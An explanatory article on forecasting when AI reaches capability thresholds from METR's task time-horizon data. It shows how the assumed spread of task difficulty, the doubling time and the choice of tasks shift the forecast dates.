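# How assumptions about task difficulty change forecasts of when AI reaches a capability threshold

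## How test results become a date for a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of performance that forecasters treat as a landmark in AI development, such as the ability to do a month of a software engineer's work. Many forecasts of when AI systems will reach such a threshold start from the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Researchers test successive systems on tasks of known length, work out how long a task each system can manage, draw a line through the results by release date, and extend it to the threshold. This method uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty, but two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. A forecaster's assumption about the size of those differences can move the forecast date while barely changing the estimated pace of progress.

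The best-known forecasts of this kind use data from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the method largely the same.

### The task suite and human time

METR's task suite is the fixed set of tasks on which it tests AI systems. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each, and they take people from about a second to about 30 hours to complete.

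One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more.

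METR typically gives an AI system eight attempts at each task, according to its March 2026 review of the method's assumptions, although its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts the number at six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For its hardest machine learning tasks, that mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

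The human time of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR researcher David Rein explained on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that some people take far longer than others and that METR did not want the slowest to dominate the result. METR (2026), a note on the limits of the measure by one of its main authors, estimates that ordinary averages would make the times only about 25% longer.

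METR drops failed attempts, so a task's measured time reflects only the people who completed it. The people it hires also start each task without knowing the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours for a capable new hire than to two hours for someone who knows the project.

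Some of METR's tasks have no successful human attempt, either because nobody tried or because nobody succeeded. A researcher usually estimates how long a human would take on these, which makes them estimated tasks. Most tasks in the suite are baselined, meaning their human time was measured, but only five of the 31 longest are. The human times could therefore be wrong for the long tasks where the forecasts begin.

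### From passes and failures to a horizon

With pass rates and human times in hand, METR fits a success curve for each AI: the probability that the AI completes a task, as a function of the task's human time. The curve has this form:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's human time. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, and it converts zero into one half. The quantities h and β describe the AI, and METR estimates them from the AI's results.

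When a task's human time t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. So h is the AI's 50% horizon, the human time at which its success curve falls to 50%. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

The other quantity, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Its meaning is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. With natural logarithms, the formula above is the same as

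p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. If β is 0.5, doubling the odds requires cutting the task to a quarter of its length. A low β means the AI's success depends only weakly on task length, so it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

The 80% horizon follows in two lines. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so (h/t)^β must equal 4, and h/t must equal 4^(1/β). Solving for the human time gives

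80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

For β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. For any success rate p, the horizon is (1/p − 1)^(1/β) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because both horizons are calculated from the same curve with two adjustable numbers.

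METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. It then repeats the fit many times on randomly redrawn sets of families, tasks and attempts to measure how much the estimate varies. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A correction to the fitting procedure in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

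### From horizons to a doubling time

To find a trend for forecasting, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model, using only models that were at or near the front of the field when they came out. It then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the horizon grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each period.

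The line has a slope and a level. If the logarithm is to base 2, each step up the scale is one doubling of the horizon, so the slope is the number of doublings per year. Its inverse is the doubling time, the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best systems to double. The level is the height of the line at a given date. Two lines can have the same doubling time but very different levels.

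For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The estimate depends on which years are included in the fit. On the enlarged suite, using older scores for the earliest models, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Anyone who extends the trend has to choose among these, and the choice changes the forecast date more when the threshold is further above current results.

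### From a line to a date

The extrapolation itself is short. If the horizon on the line is H today and it doubles every D months, then after n doublings it is H·2^n. Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for n gives the number of doublings still to go, and each of them takes D months:

threshold date = start date + doubling time × log2(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose, for example, that a developer releases an AI on 1 January 2026, and it passes 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Those rates fit a success curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1, so the 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. Suppose also that the best AI had a 50% horizon of one hour in January 2025 and two hours in July 2025. On a log scale, the three 50% horizons lie on a straight line with a doubling time of six months.

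A threshold of 167 hours is about 42 times the starting value of four hours, which is 5.4 doublings (log2 of 42). At six months per doubling, that takes 32 months and puts the threshold date in September 2028. A forecaster who requires 80% success starts from one hour instead of four. This adds two doublings, which delays the date by twelve months to September 2029, provided β stays the same.

METR's threshold is 167 hours, which is one working month. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outdo most experts given a month would surpass people at tasks such as founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They also chose it because new employees take roughly a month to learn enough about their workplace to become useful.

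The other common threshold, 125 years, comes from a model that forecasts when AI will automate its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend, adjusts it for changes in computing power, labour and automation, and estimates when the adjusted trend will reach the horizon of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put that horizon at 125 years because he judged that full automation of coding would require it. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo agreed in the comments that this was "complete overkill" for the purpose and said that he used a lower number. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's results, still uses the figure as a reference point, giving dates for both one month and 125 years. Both thresholds are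 far longer than the longest task in the suite.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

The calculation so far measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Consider two tasks that each take a skilled programmer two hours. One is to write a converter for a well-documented file format, with automatic tests that show at once what is still wrong. The other is to find an intermittent bug that leaves no error message and no hint of where to look. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems had particular trouble where feedback was unclear or where they had to find the relevant information themselves. An AI might well write the converter on every attempt and never find the bug, yet METR's success curve assigns both tasks the same probability of success because they have the same human time, t.

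The way METR times people adds to the problem, because it leaves out failed attempts, so a task's human time barely reflects whether the task requires rare knowledge. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for a person who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answered that METR wants to set expertise aside, since AI systems already solve problems that very few people can and still fail at much simpler work.

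METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, show how much an AI's success rate can differ between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of that length were all equally hard for it, each attempt would be close to a coin toss, and GPT-5 would pass eight attempts out of eight on only about one task in 256. Run-to-run noise, the variation in outcome when the same AI attempts the same task several times, contributes to the mixed results but cannot explain the tasks that GPT-5 always passed or always failed. Errors in the recorded human times may explain some of those.

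The difficulty spread measures this variation as the standard deviation of task difficulty for an AI among tasks that take humans the same time, counted in doublings of human time. Its square is the residual difficulty variance. A two-hour task that is as hard for the AI as an average eight-hour task is two doublings above the average for its length, and one as hard as an average half-hour task is two doublings below. If the difficulty spread is two doublings and the distribution is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of two-hour tasks fall between those points.

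The spread matters most to forecasts that demand reliability. If an AI's success rate on tasks of average difficulty is held fixed, a wider assumed spread means that tasks must be shorter for the AI to pass 80% of a random selection, because the hard ones lower the pass rate. If the spread is about the same at every length and for every AI, a wider assumption shortens all the 80% horizons by the same factor, so the trend line moves down but keeps its slope. Suppose that in the invented example it cuts them to a quarter, from one hour to 15 minutes for the newest AI. The table compares this change with keeping the original spread and lengthening the doubling time from six months to seven from January 2026 onwards. In the table, a year is twelve working months, so 125 years is about 250,000 hours.

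| Assumptions (80% success) | Date for one working month | Date for 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 1 hour, doubling time of 6 months | September 2029 | December 2034 |
| Wider spread: horizon of 15 minutes, doubling time of 6 months | September 2030 | December 2035 |
| Slower trend: horizon of 1 hour, doubling time of 7 months | April 2030 | June 2036 |

In the example, a wider assumed spread delays both threshold dates by 12 months but, by construction, leaves the doubling time at six months. The spread therefore affects the dates more than it affects the slope of the trend. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the spread affects the dates more than uncertainty about the slope does, which is true for the one-month threshold but not for the 125-year one. The slower trend delays the first by about seven months, less than the 12-month delay from the wider spread, but delays the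 second by 18. Each further doubling between the current horizon and the threshold adds a month to the delay from the slower trend and nothing to the delay from the wider spread.

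## Why difficulty spread moves the date but not the doubling time

The invented example assumed that a wider spread cut the 80% horizon to a quarter, which delayed both dates by 12 months. The actual size of the cut depends on the spread and on the success rate the forecaster requires. Counting every length in doublings makes the derivation simplest.

### The horizon in doublings

An AI's margin on a task is log2 h50 − log2 t, where h50 is the AI's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes people. With a four-hour horizon, the margin is two doublings on a one-hour task, zero on a four-hour task and minus two on a 16-hour task.

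The AI can fail despite a positive margin, either because the task is harder for it than most tasks of that length or because the attempt goes worse than usual. Suppose the task's extra difficulty and the attempt's shortfall are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ (the difficulty spread) and s (the run-to-run noise), both in doublings. The AI passes when its margin exceeds the sum of the extra difficulty and the shortfall. Variances of independent quantities add, so this sum has standard deviation S = √(s² + σ²), the total spread.

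The probability of passing a randomly chosen task of length t is then

p = Φ((log2 h50 − log2 t) / S)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To find the horizon for a success rate p, let z_p be the number for which Φ(z_p) = p. The margin must equal z_p·S, which gives

log2 h_p = log2 h50 − z_p·√(s² + σ²)

For a 50% success rate z_p is zero, for 80% it is 0.84 and for 99% it is 2.33.

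This is the marginal horizon, because it averages over the easy and hard tasks of each length. The typical horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, so it leaves out σ and equals log2 h50 − z_p·s. The two horizons are equal at a 50% success rate, and the gap between them grows as the required success rate rises.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, build their success curve in the same way. They give each task a normally distributed difficulty around the average for its length, then average the AI's chance of success over that distribution. They use a logistic curve for the chance of success at a given difficulty, so they have to compute the average numerically. Replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve gives the formula above.

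METR's success curve is logistic, and its 80% horizon lies 2/β doublings below its 50% horizon. This gap corresponds to 0.84·S for a normal curve, so a shallow curve, which has a low β, implies a large total spread. When β is 1, a normal and a logistic curve that agree at 50% and 80% have 99% horizons that differ by about one doubling.

### From the horizon to the date

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every D months. Each doubling raises log2 h50 by one. If s and σ stay the same, the term z_p·S does not change, so log2 h_p also rises by one. On a logarithmic plot, the horizons for every success rate are therefore parallel lines with the same doubling time, and the difficulty spread sets only the vertical distance between them.

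The line for success rate p reaches a threshold T at

date = start date + D·(log2(T/h50) + z_p·√(s² + σ²))

The term containing σ, D·z_p·√(s² + σ²), does not contain T, so changing σ moves the date for one working month and the date for 125 years by the same number of months.

The table uses a doubling time of four months and run-to-run noise of one doubling. It compares difficulty spreads of one doubling and 2.23 doublings (a factor of 4.7 in human time).

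| Success rate | Distance below the 50% horizon, σ = 1 | Distance below the 50% horizon, σ = 2.23 | Delay in reaching any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | none |
| 80% | 1.19 doublings | 2.06 doublings | 3.5 months |
| 99% | 3.29 doublings | 5.69 doublings | 9.6 months |

The larger value of σ is realistic. With s = 1, it makes the 50% horizon 4.2 times as long as the 80% horizon, at the low end of the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues measured.

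For success rates under 50%, the effect reverses because z_p is negative. With a wider spread, more tasks of every length are unusually easy, so an AI completes some very long tasks sooner. In the example, the date at which an AI completes 20% of month-long tasks moves 3.5 months earlier. Learning that the spread is wider than expected should therefore move forecasts of first successes earlier and forecasts of dependable performance later.

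Real horizons have behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, a difference within the margin of error. They estimated a separate β for each AI, so the two doubling times could have differed if newer systems had much steeper or shallower success curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested more directly whether systems can share a β, by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A single β for all systems predicted better than a separate β for each, and Nguyen and Fithian later found the same on most of their own measures. A shared β makes the lines for the two horizons parallel, although METR interprets the result more cautiously, as a sign that estimating a separate β for each system adds more noise than information.

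The table also holds h50 fixed while σ changes. This isolates the effect of the spread, but in a real fit both can change at once. For example, when METR changed how failures on very short tasks affected its fitted curve, the 50% and 80% horizons of the strongest model it tested moved in opposite directions.

### When some tasks are out of reach

The normal distribution allows very hard tasks but no impossible ones, since a strong enough AI eventually passes any task. Suppose instead that a share u of tasks at every length is unsolvable for AI, whatever its horizon on the rest. The success rate becomes

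p = (1 − u)·Φ((log2 h50 − log2 t) / S)

where h50 is now the 50% horizon on the solvable tasks alone. To pass half of all tasks when 20% are unsolvable, an AI has to pass 62.5% of the solvable ones (0.5/0.8). The corresponding z is 0.32. With s = 1 and σ = 2.23, this costs 0.32 × 2.44, or about 0.8 doublings, and delays the 50% date by about three months. So the 50% date no longer escapes the effect of difficulty spread.

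To reach an 80% success rate, the AI would have to pass every solvable task, which under the formula requires infinite ability. Its success rate approaches 80% but never reaches it, so there is no 80% horizon from which to extrapolate a threshold date.

Much smaller shares of unsolvable tasks matter at higher success rates. In one of its alternative fits, METR multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, loosely based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Such slips can happen on any task, but they lower the average success rate just as an unsolvable share of 0.5% would. In the example, that share delays the 80% date by about four days and the 99% date by about two and a half months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that if some test tasks were broken or unfair, scores might level off at 98%, and every model's estimated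 99% horizon would then be zero.

How a forecaster should treat unsolvable tasks depends on why they are unsolvable. Broken test tasks don't measure an AI's ability to do real work, so the forecaster should repair or remove them. Tasks that require an ability current systems lack, such as seeing an image clearly enough to solve the problem in it, belong in the forecast if the work that defines the threshold also includes such tasks.

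A constant share of unsolvable tasks does not change the doubling time wherever a horizon exists. If new systems learn to do tasks that no earlier system could, the share falls and the measured trend speeds up. Suppose the share falls from 20% to zero over two years while the horizon on solvable tasks doubles every four months. The 50% horizon then gains the usual six doublings plus the 0.8 doublings by which the unsolvable tasks had lowered it, so it appears to double about every 3.5 months. Extending that faster trend would be a mistake, because the share cannot fall below zero.

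### When the spread changes with task length

The derivation also assumed that σ and s are the same for short and long tasks, but the total spread could shrink or grow with length. A month-long project combines many smaller pieces of work, and if some are unusually easy for the AI and others unusually hard, the differences could partly average out. But a long project can also depend on one step that the AI cannot manage, in which case averaging does not help.

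Let it grow by m doublings for each doubling of task length, so that S = S0 + m·log2 t. Putting this into the condition for success rate p and solving for the horizon gives

log2 h_p = (log2 h50 − z_p·S0) / (1 + z_p·m)

Each doubling of the 50% horizon now raises the p-horizon by 1/(1 + z_p·m) doublings, so the doubling time of the p-horizon is D·(1 + z_p·m). If m = 0.1, the total spread grows by one doubling when tasks become about a thousand times longer. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, the 80% horizon then doubles every 4.3 months and the 99% horizon every 4.9 months. If m is −0.1 instead, the 80% horizon doubles every 3.7 months.

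Here the difficulty spread does affect the slope, and the delay no longer has the same length for every threshold. What counts for the date is the total spread among tasks as long as the threshold itself:

date = start date + D·(log2(T/h50) + z_p·S(T))

If the spread is changing, forecasters can extend the measured 80% line, which includes that change, and assume that it continues at the same rate beyond the tested lengths. Or they can extend the 50% line and subtract a fixed gap for reliability, which assumes that the spread stops changing.

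Taken at face value, the doubling times that Kwa and colleagues found imply an m of about −0.02, which is close to no change. But this is weak evidence about tasks that take a working month (167 hours), because it comes from AI systems' horizons between 2019 and early 2025, which were all under two hours. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model lets the spread change with task length, using one smooth curve for the variation between families of similar tasks and another for the variation between individual tasks. However, they fitted these curves to tasks of up to 30 hours, so the curves cannot establish the spread among tasks of 167 hours.

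### When there are few tasks near the horizon

So far we have treated the horizon on each date as known. In practice, METR estimates it from a limited sample of tasks, which can include too many easy or too many hard ones. This imbalance causes a larger error in the estimated horizon when the difficulty spread is wider.

Tasks near an AI's horizon provide most of the information about where it lies, because the AI passes nearly all much shorter tasks and fails nearly all much longer ones. With n independent tasks near the horizon, their average difficulty typically differs from the true average for their length by σ/√n (the standard error). For five tasks and σ = 2.23, that is one doubling. If the five tasks are one doubling easier than average, the AI's horizon looks twice as long as it is, and at four months per doubling, every threshold date, including the 50% date, comes out four months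 too early. With σ = 1, the standard error for five tasks would be less than half a doubling.

Five is a realistic number, because only five of METR's tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of that year's best models. Fourteen tasks with a spread of 2.23 leave an error of 0.6 doublings. Tasks from the same family resemble one another, so the number of independent tasks is smaller.

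METR's confidence intervals are consistent with errors of this size. METR says that uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. If that range is a 95% interval, the standard error is about half a doubling, which is what roughly 20 independent tasks would give at σ = 2.23. The intervals also narrowed when METR added tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Measured in doublings, the distance to the upper limit shrank to 56% of its earlier value. Under the square-root rule, the added long tasks alone would have shrunk it to 67%.

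Most of this error does not affect the doubling time. METR runs every model on the same tasks, so an accidentally easy set raises all the horizons together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. For the same reason, METR considers comparisons between two models somewhat more precise than either model's horizon, though still too imprecise for a 10% or 20% lead to mean much.

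Models share only part of the error, because an early model's horizon depends mostly on short tasks and a recent model's mostly on long ones, and a suite can have easy short tasks and hard long ones. Suppose the tasks at each end of the trend introduce an independent error of one doubling. The measured rise between the two ends would then typically be off by √2, or about 1.4, doublings. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and OpenAI o3's was 110 minutes, a rise of almost 12 doublings, so the slope would be off by about 12%. Over a rise of four doublings, the same errors would put it off by 35%. Trends fitted to the last year or two are therefore much more sensitive to the choice of tasks than the trend since 2019.

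A few tasks can also favor one system. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, at just under 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to seven hours and 11 minutes, or by roughly three-quarters of a doubling. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of open-ended machine learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the scores reflect real skill at that type of problem. Even so, an error or advantage specific to one recent model changes the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, because that model is at the end of the line.

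### What the test results already contain

METR's published 80% horizon already includes the difficulty spread among the tasks in the suite, so correcting the figure for that spread would usually be a mistake.

The success curve depends on s and σ only through s² + σ². For example, a steady AI with s = 1 and σ = 2.23 and an erratic one with s = 2.23 and σ = 1 both have a total spread of 2.44. If they also have the same 50% horizon, their success rates are identical at every task length. With only one attempt at each task, no amount of data could distinguish them.

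A second attempt at each task can distinguish Steady from Erratic. On tasks as long as their 50% horizon, Steady passes both attempts at 41% of tasks and fails both at another 41%, because the outcome depends mainly on the task. Erratic passes both at 28% and fails both at 28%. Agreement between attempts at the same task therefore shows how much of the total spread comes from the task and how much from the attempt.

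The agreement between attempts seen in GPT-5's results appears throughout METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and human time alone set the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. This is strong evidence that much of the total spread is not run-to-run noise, though tasks that are hard for every AI may not explain all of the excess agreement. Some tasks may be hard for one system and easy for another, and Nguyen and Fithian include a separate term for this in their model. An error in a task's recorded human time also produces agreement, because it makes the task look unusually easy or hard on every attempt.

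Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a closely related result. Several analysts had fitted METR's success curve and concluded that an AI's risk of failing declines as it works through a task. Zhao shows that for β of 1 or less, exactly the same curve would appear if the risk were constant within each task but differed between tasks. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but repeated attempts at each task are, provided that the attempts are independent and the distribution of difficulty does not change with task length.

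The first assumption could fail if, for example, a technical fault affects several attempts that METR launches together. Their results would then agree for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and an analyst would overestimate σ. Zhao compared attempts from the same batch with attempts from different batches and found no clear sign of this. But the test was weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5–13% of the time.

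If a curve fitted directly to passes and failures already contains the total spread, assumptions about σ change the forecast in two situations. One is when a forecaster separates the spread into its parts. An analyst who estimates each task's difficulty and then reports the typical horizon leaves σ out of the answer. Steady's typical 80% horizon is 0.84 doublings below the 50% horizon, and its marginal 80% horizon is 2.06 below, so using the typical horizon makes the forecast date almost five months earlier at a four-month doubling time. At 99%, the date is more than 13 months earlier. The opposite mistake is to take an 80% horizon from METR's fitted curve and reduce it again for difficulty spread, which counts σ twice and makes Steady's 80% date nearly three months too late.

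The other situation is when the tasks at the threshold differ from the tasks in the suite. The fitted curve reflects the spread in difficulty among METR's tasks, which METR chose, wrote and made automatically gradable. Month-long tasks in a real company could have a wider spread, which would make the 80% date later than the fitted curve implies. They could also be harder on average than their length suggests. If they are harder by δ doublings, every date, including the 50% date, is later by D·δ. METR warns that its task distribution is not sharply defined and that other reasonable choices could give quite different trends. For example, all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Reanalyzing the existing results can't show how large the spread would be on such projects, because the data doesn't include any.

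### How errors in the level and the slope affect the date

A threshold date inherits errors from the level of the trend, from the total spread and from the doubling time. To see how they combine, write the date as

date = start date + D·k

where k is the number of doublings still to go, log2(T/h50) + z_p·S. A small error in k moves the date by D times the error. A small error in D moves it by k times the error, because the error recurs with every doubling. If the errors are independent, squaring and averaging them gives the variance of the date:

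Var(date) ≈ D²·(Var(log2 h50) + z_p²·Var(S)) + k²·Var(D)

This approximation is called the delta method. The square root of the variance is the standard error of the date. The first part of the formula, which contains the errors in the level and the spread, does not depend on how far away the threshold is, while the second part, which contains the error in the doubling time, grows with the square of that distance.

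The start date in the formula should be the average date of the data points, because that is the only date at which the errors in the fitted line's level and slope are independent. A forecaster who starts from the date of the newest model has to add a covariance term, because an error that makes the line too steep also makes it too high at recent dates.

Suppose the line is at four hours on the average date, with a standard error of one doubling, and the doubling time is four months, with a standard error of half a month. For the 50% horizon, z_p is zero, so the spread does not affect the date. One working month is 5.4 doublings above four hours. The level contributes a standard error of four months to the date and the doubling time contributes 2.7 months, for a combined standard error of 4.8 months. For 125 years, which is almost 16 doublings above four hours, the level still contributes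 four months but the doubling time contributes eight, for a combined standard error of 8.9 months. The two contributions are equal at eight doublings, or about six working months.

Kwa and colleagues give a starker example based on OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a horizon of one working month would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

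The formula also comes fairly close to their simulated uncertainty. Their 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to a standard error of about 19 days. If the average date of their data is about mid-2023, their central forecast for one working month, mid-2029, is 10.6 doublings later. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone then gives the date a standard error of about 200 days, or an 80% interval 1.4 years wide. Their simulations, which also varied the tasks, the attempts and the models, gave an 80% interval about two years wide.

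The delta method gives a symmetric error range for the date, which is inaccurate when the error in the rate of progress is large. Suppose a threshold is six doublings away and the horizon doubles three times a year, so AI should reach the threshold in two years. If the true rate is four doublings a year, AI reaches it six months earlier, but if the true rate is two, AI reaches it a year later. Equal errors in the rate therefore produce a longer tail of late dates than of early ones.

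The same arithmetic gives the number of doublings to the threshold beyond which an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the difficulty spread. If a forecaster assumes a spread of one doubling and the true spread is 2.23, a half-month error in the doubling time shifts the 80% date as much as the spread error does when the threshold is seven doublings away. For the 99% date, the two errors have equal effects at about 19 doublings.

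## The case for extrapolating the trend as measured

An error in the slope shifts the forecast date further with every doubling still to go, while an error in the level shifts it by a fixed amount. A forecaster can therefore tolerate a rough level and concentrate on getting the slope right. Thomas Kwa, one of the two lead authors on METR's 2025 paper, takes this position in METR's note on the limits of time horizons. He considers the most important numbers to be the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when a straight line through the data reaches one working month, which he puts at 2030. The exact horizon of any particular model matters much less to him. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Those values are 0.9 doublings apart,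 so at his long-run pace the difference moves a threshold date by about six months.

Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their time-horizon estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still imply that in under a decade AI agents will complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at their doubling time of 207 days.

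On this view, the difficulty spread is one more source of error in the level. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. A forecaster who needs 80% reliability can then extend the measured 80% line without estimating the spread. Moss, who wrote the 2026 reanalysis of METR's results, argues instead for modelling the spread explicitly.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do worse on one group of tasks than another while improving at the same rate on both. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 their success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy group.

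However, a rough estimate of the time horizon is acceptable only if the error is modest. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about three years or more at the long-run pace, so a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to when it will reach one on screen-based tasks.

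The case for extrapolation also depends on the choice of an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues found that exponential growth explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. With only 12 frontier models, they thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. A curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential early on, and small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. They accept that growth could eventually become faster than exponential, but they did not quantify that possibility.

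### How far the one-month date moves

To see how well the data determined the one-month date, Kwa and colleagues changed one input at a time, refitted the trend and recorded the new date, repeating this 10,000 times for each input. Three of the changes redrew the tasks, the attempts or the models at random, to reflect the limited number of each. A fourth varied the analysis, using ten combinations of settings for how much weight large task families get and how strongly the fit penalizes steep success curves. The fifth multiplied every task's human time by a random factor, based on how much people's measured times varied.

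The random errors in human time resemble a wider difficulty spread, because they make some tasks look unusually hard or easy for their length. In METR's note, Kwa reports that these errors had minimal impact on the results. That fits the derivation, in which a spread that is the same at all lengths barely changes the 50% line. The test is limited, though, because it adds independent errors to human times that already contain some, and it leaves out any error shared by all long tasks.

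The paper gives the resulting range for one working month as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. Only the second range matches the 80% interval of about two years around mid-2029.

The biggest shift that Kwa and colleagues describe came from changing which years' models they included in the fit. When they used only models from 2024 and 2025, about half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. This made the forecast date roughly two years earlier, a shift as large as the width of the 80% interval. They had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on just seven frontier models.

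The authors attribute most of their uncertainty to possible future changes in the trend and to differences between METR's tasks and real work. None of the perturbations covers either, so the two-year interval is too narrow to serve as a forecast interval. It describes how precisely the test results determine the trend line assuming the trend continues.

### Whether errors in difficulty cancel

METR's confidence in the slope depends on errors shifting every system's horizon together. Whether the published intervals reflect this depends on how METR resampled the tasks. Joint resampling draws one set of tasks, recalculates every system's horizon on that set and fits a line, while separate resampling draws a new set for each system.

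Suppose two systems' horizons are four doublings apart, and the choice of tasks gives each horizon a standard error of half a doubling, all of it shared. If both systems are scored on the same resampled tasks, the gap stays at four doublings every time. Resampling tasks separately for each system can give one an easy set and the other a hard one, which gives the gap a spurious standard error of 0.7 doublings.

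Separate resampling would exaggerate the uncertainty in the slope but understate the uncertainty in the level. Across 12 systems, separate errors of half a doubling average out to about 0.14 doublings, but the real error is shared, so it remains half a doubling. At 207 days per doubling, the level would appear to add one month to the error in the date, when it really adds about three and a half.

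METR's descriptions don't make clear which method it used. Kwa and colleagues write that the errors are highly correlated between models, which suggests joint resampling. METR's March 2026 review of its assumptions describes resampling "independently for each LLM", but that sentence is about the intervals for individual horizons, and METR could have used a different procedure for the trend's interval.

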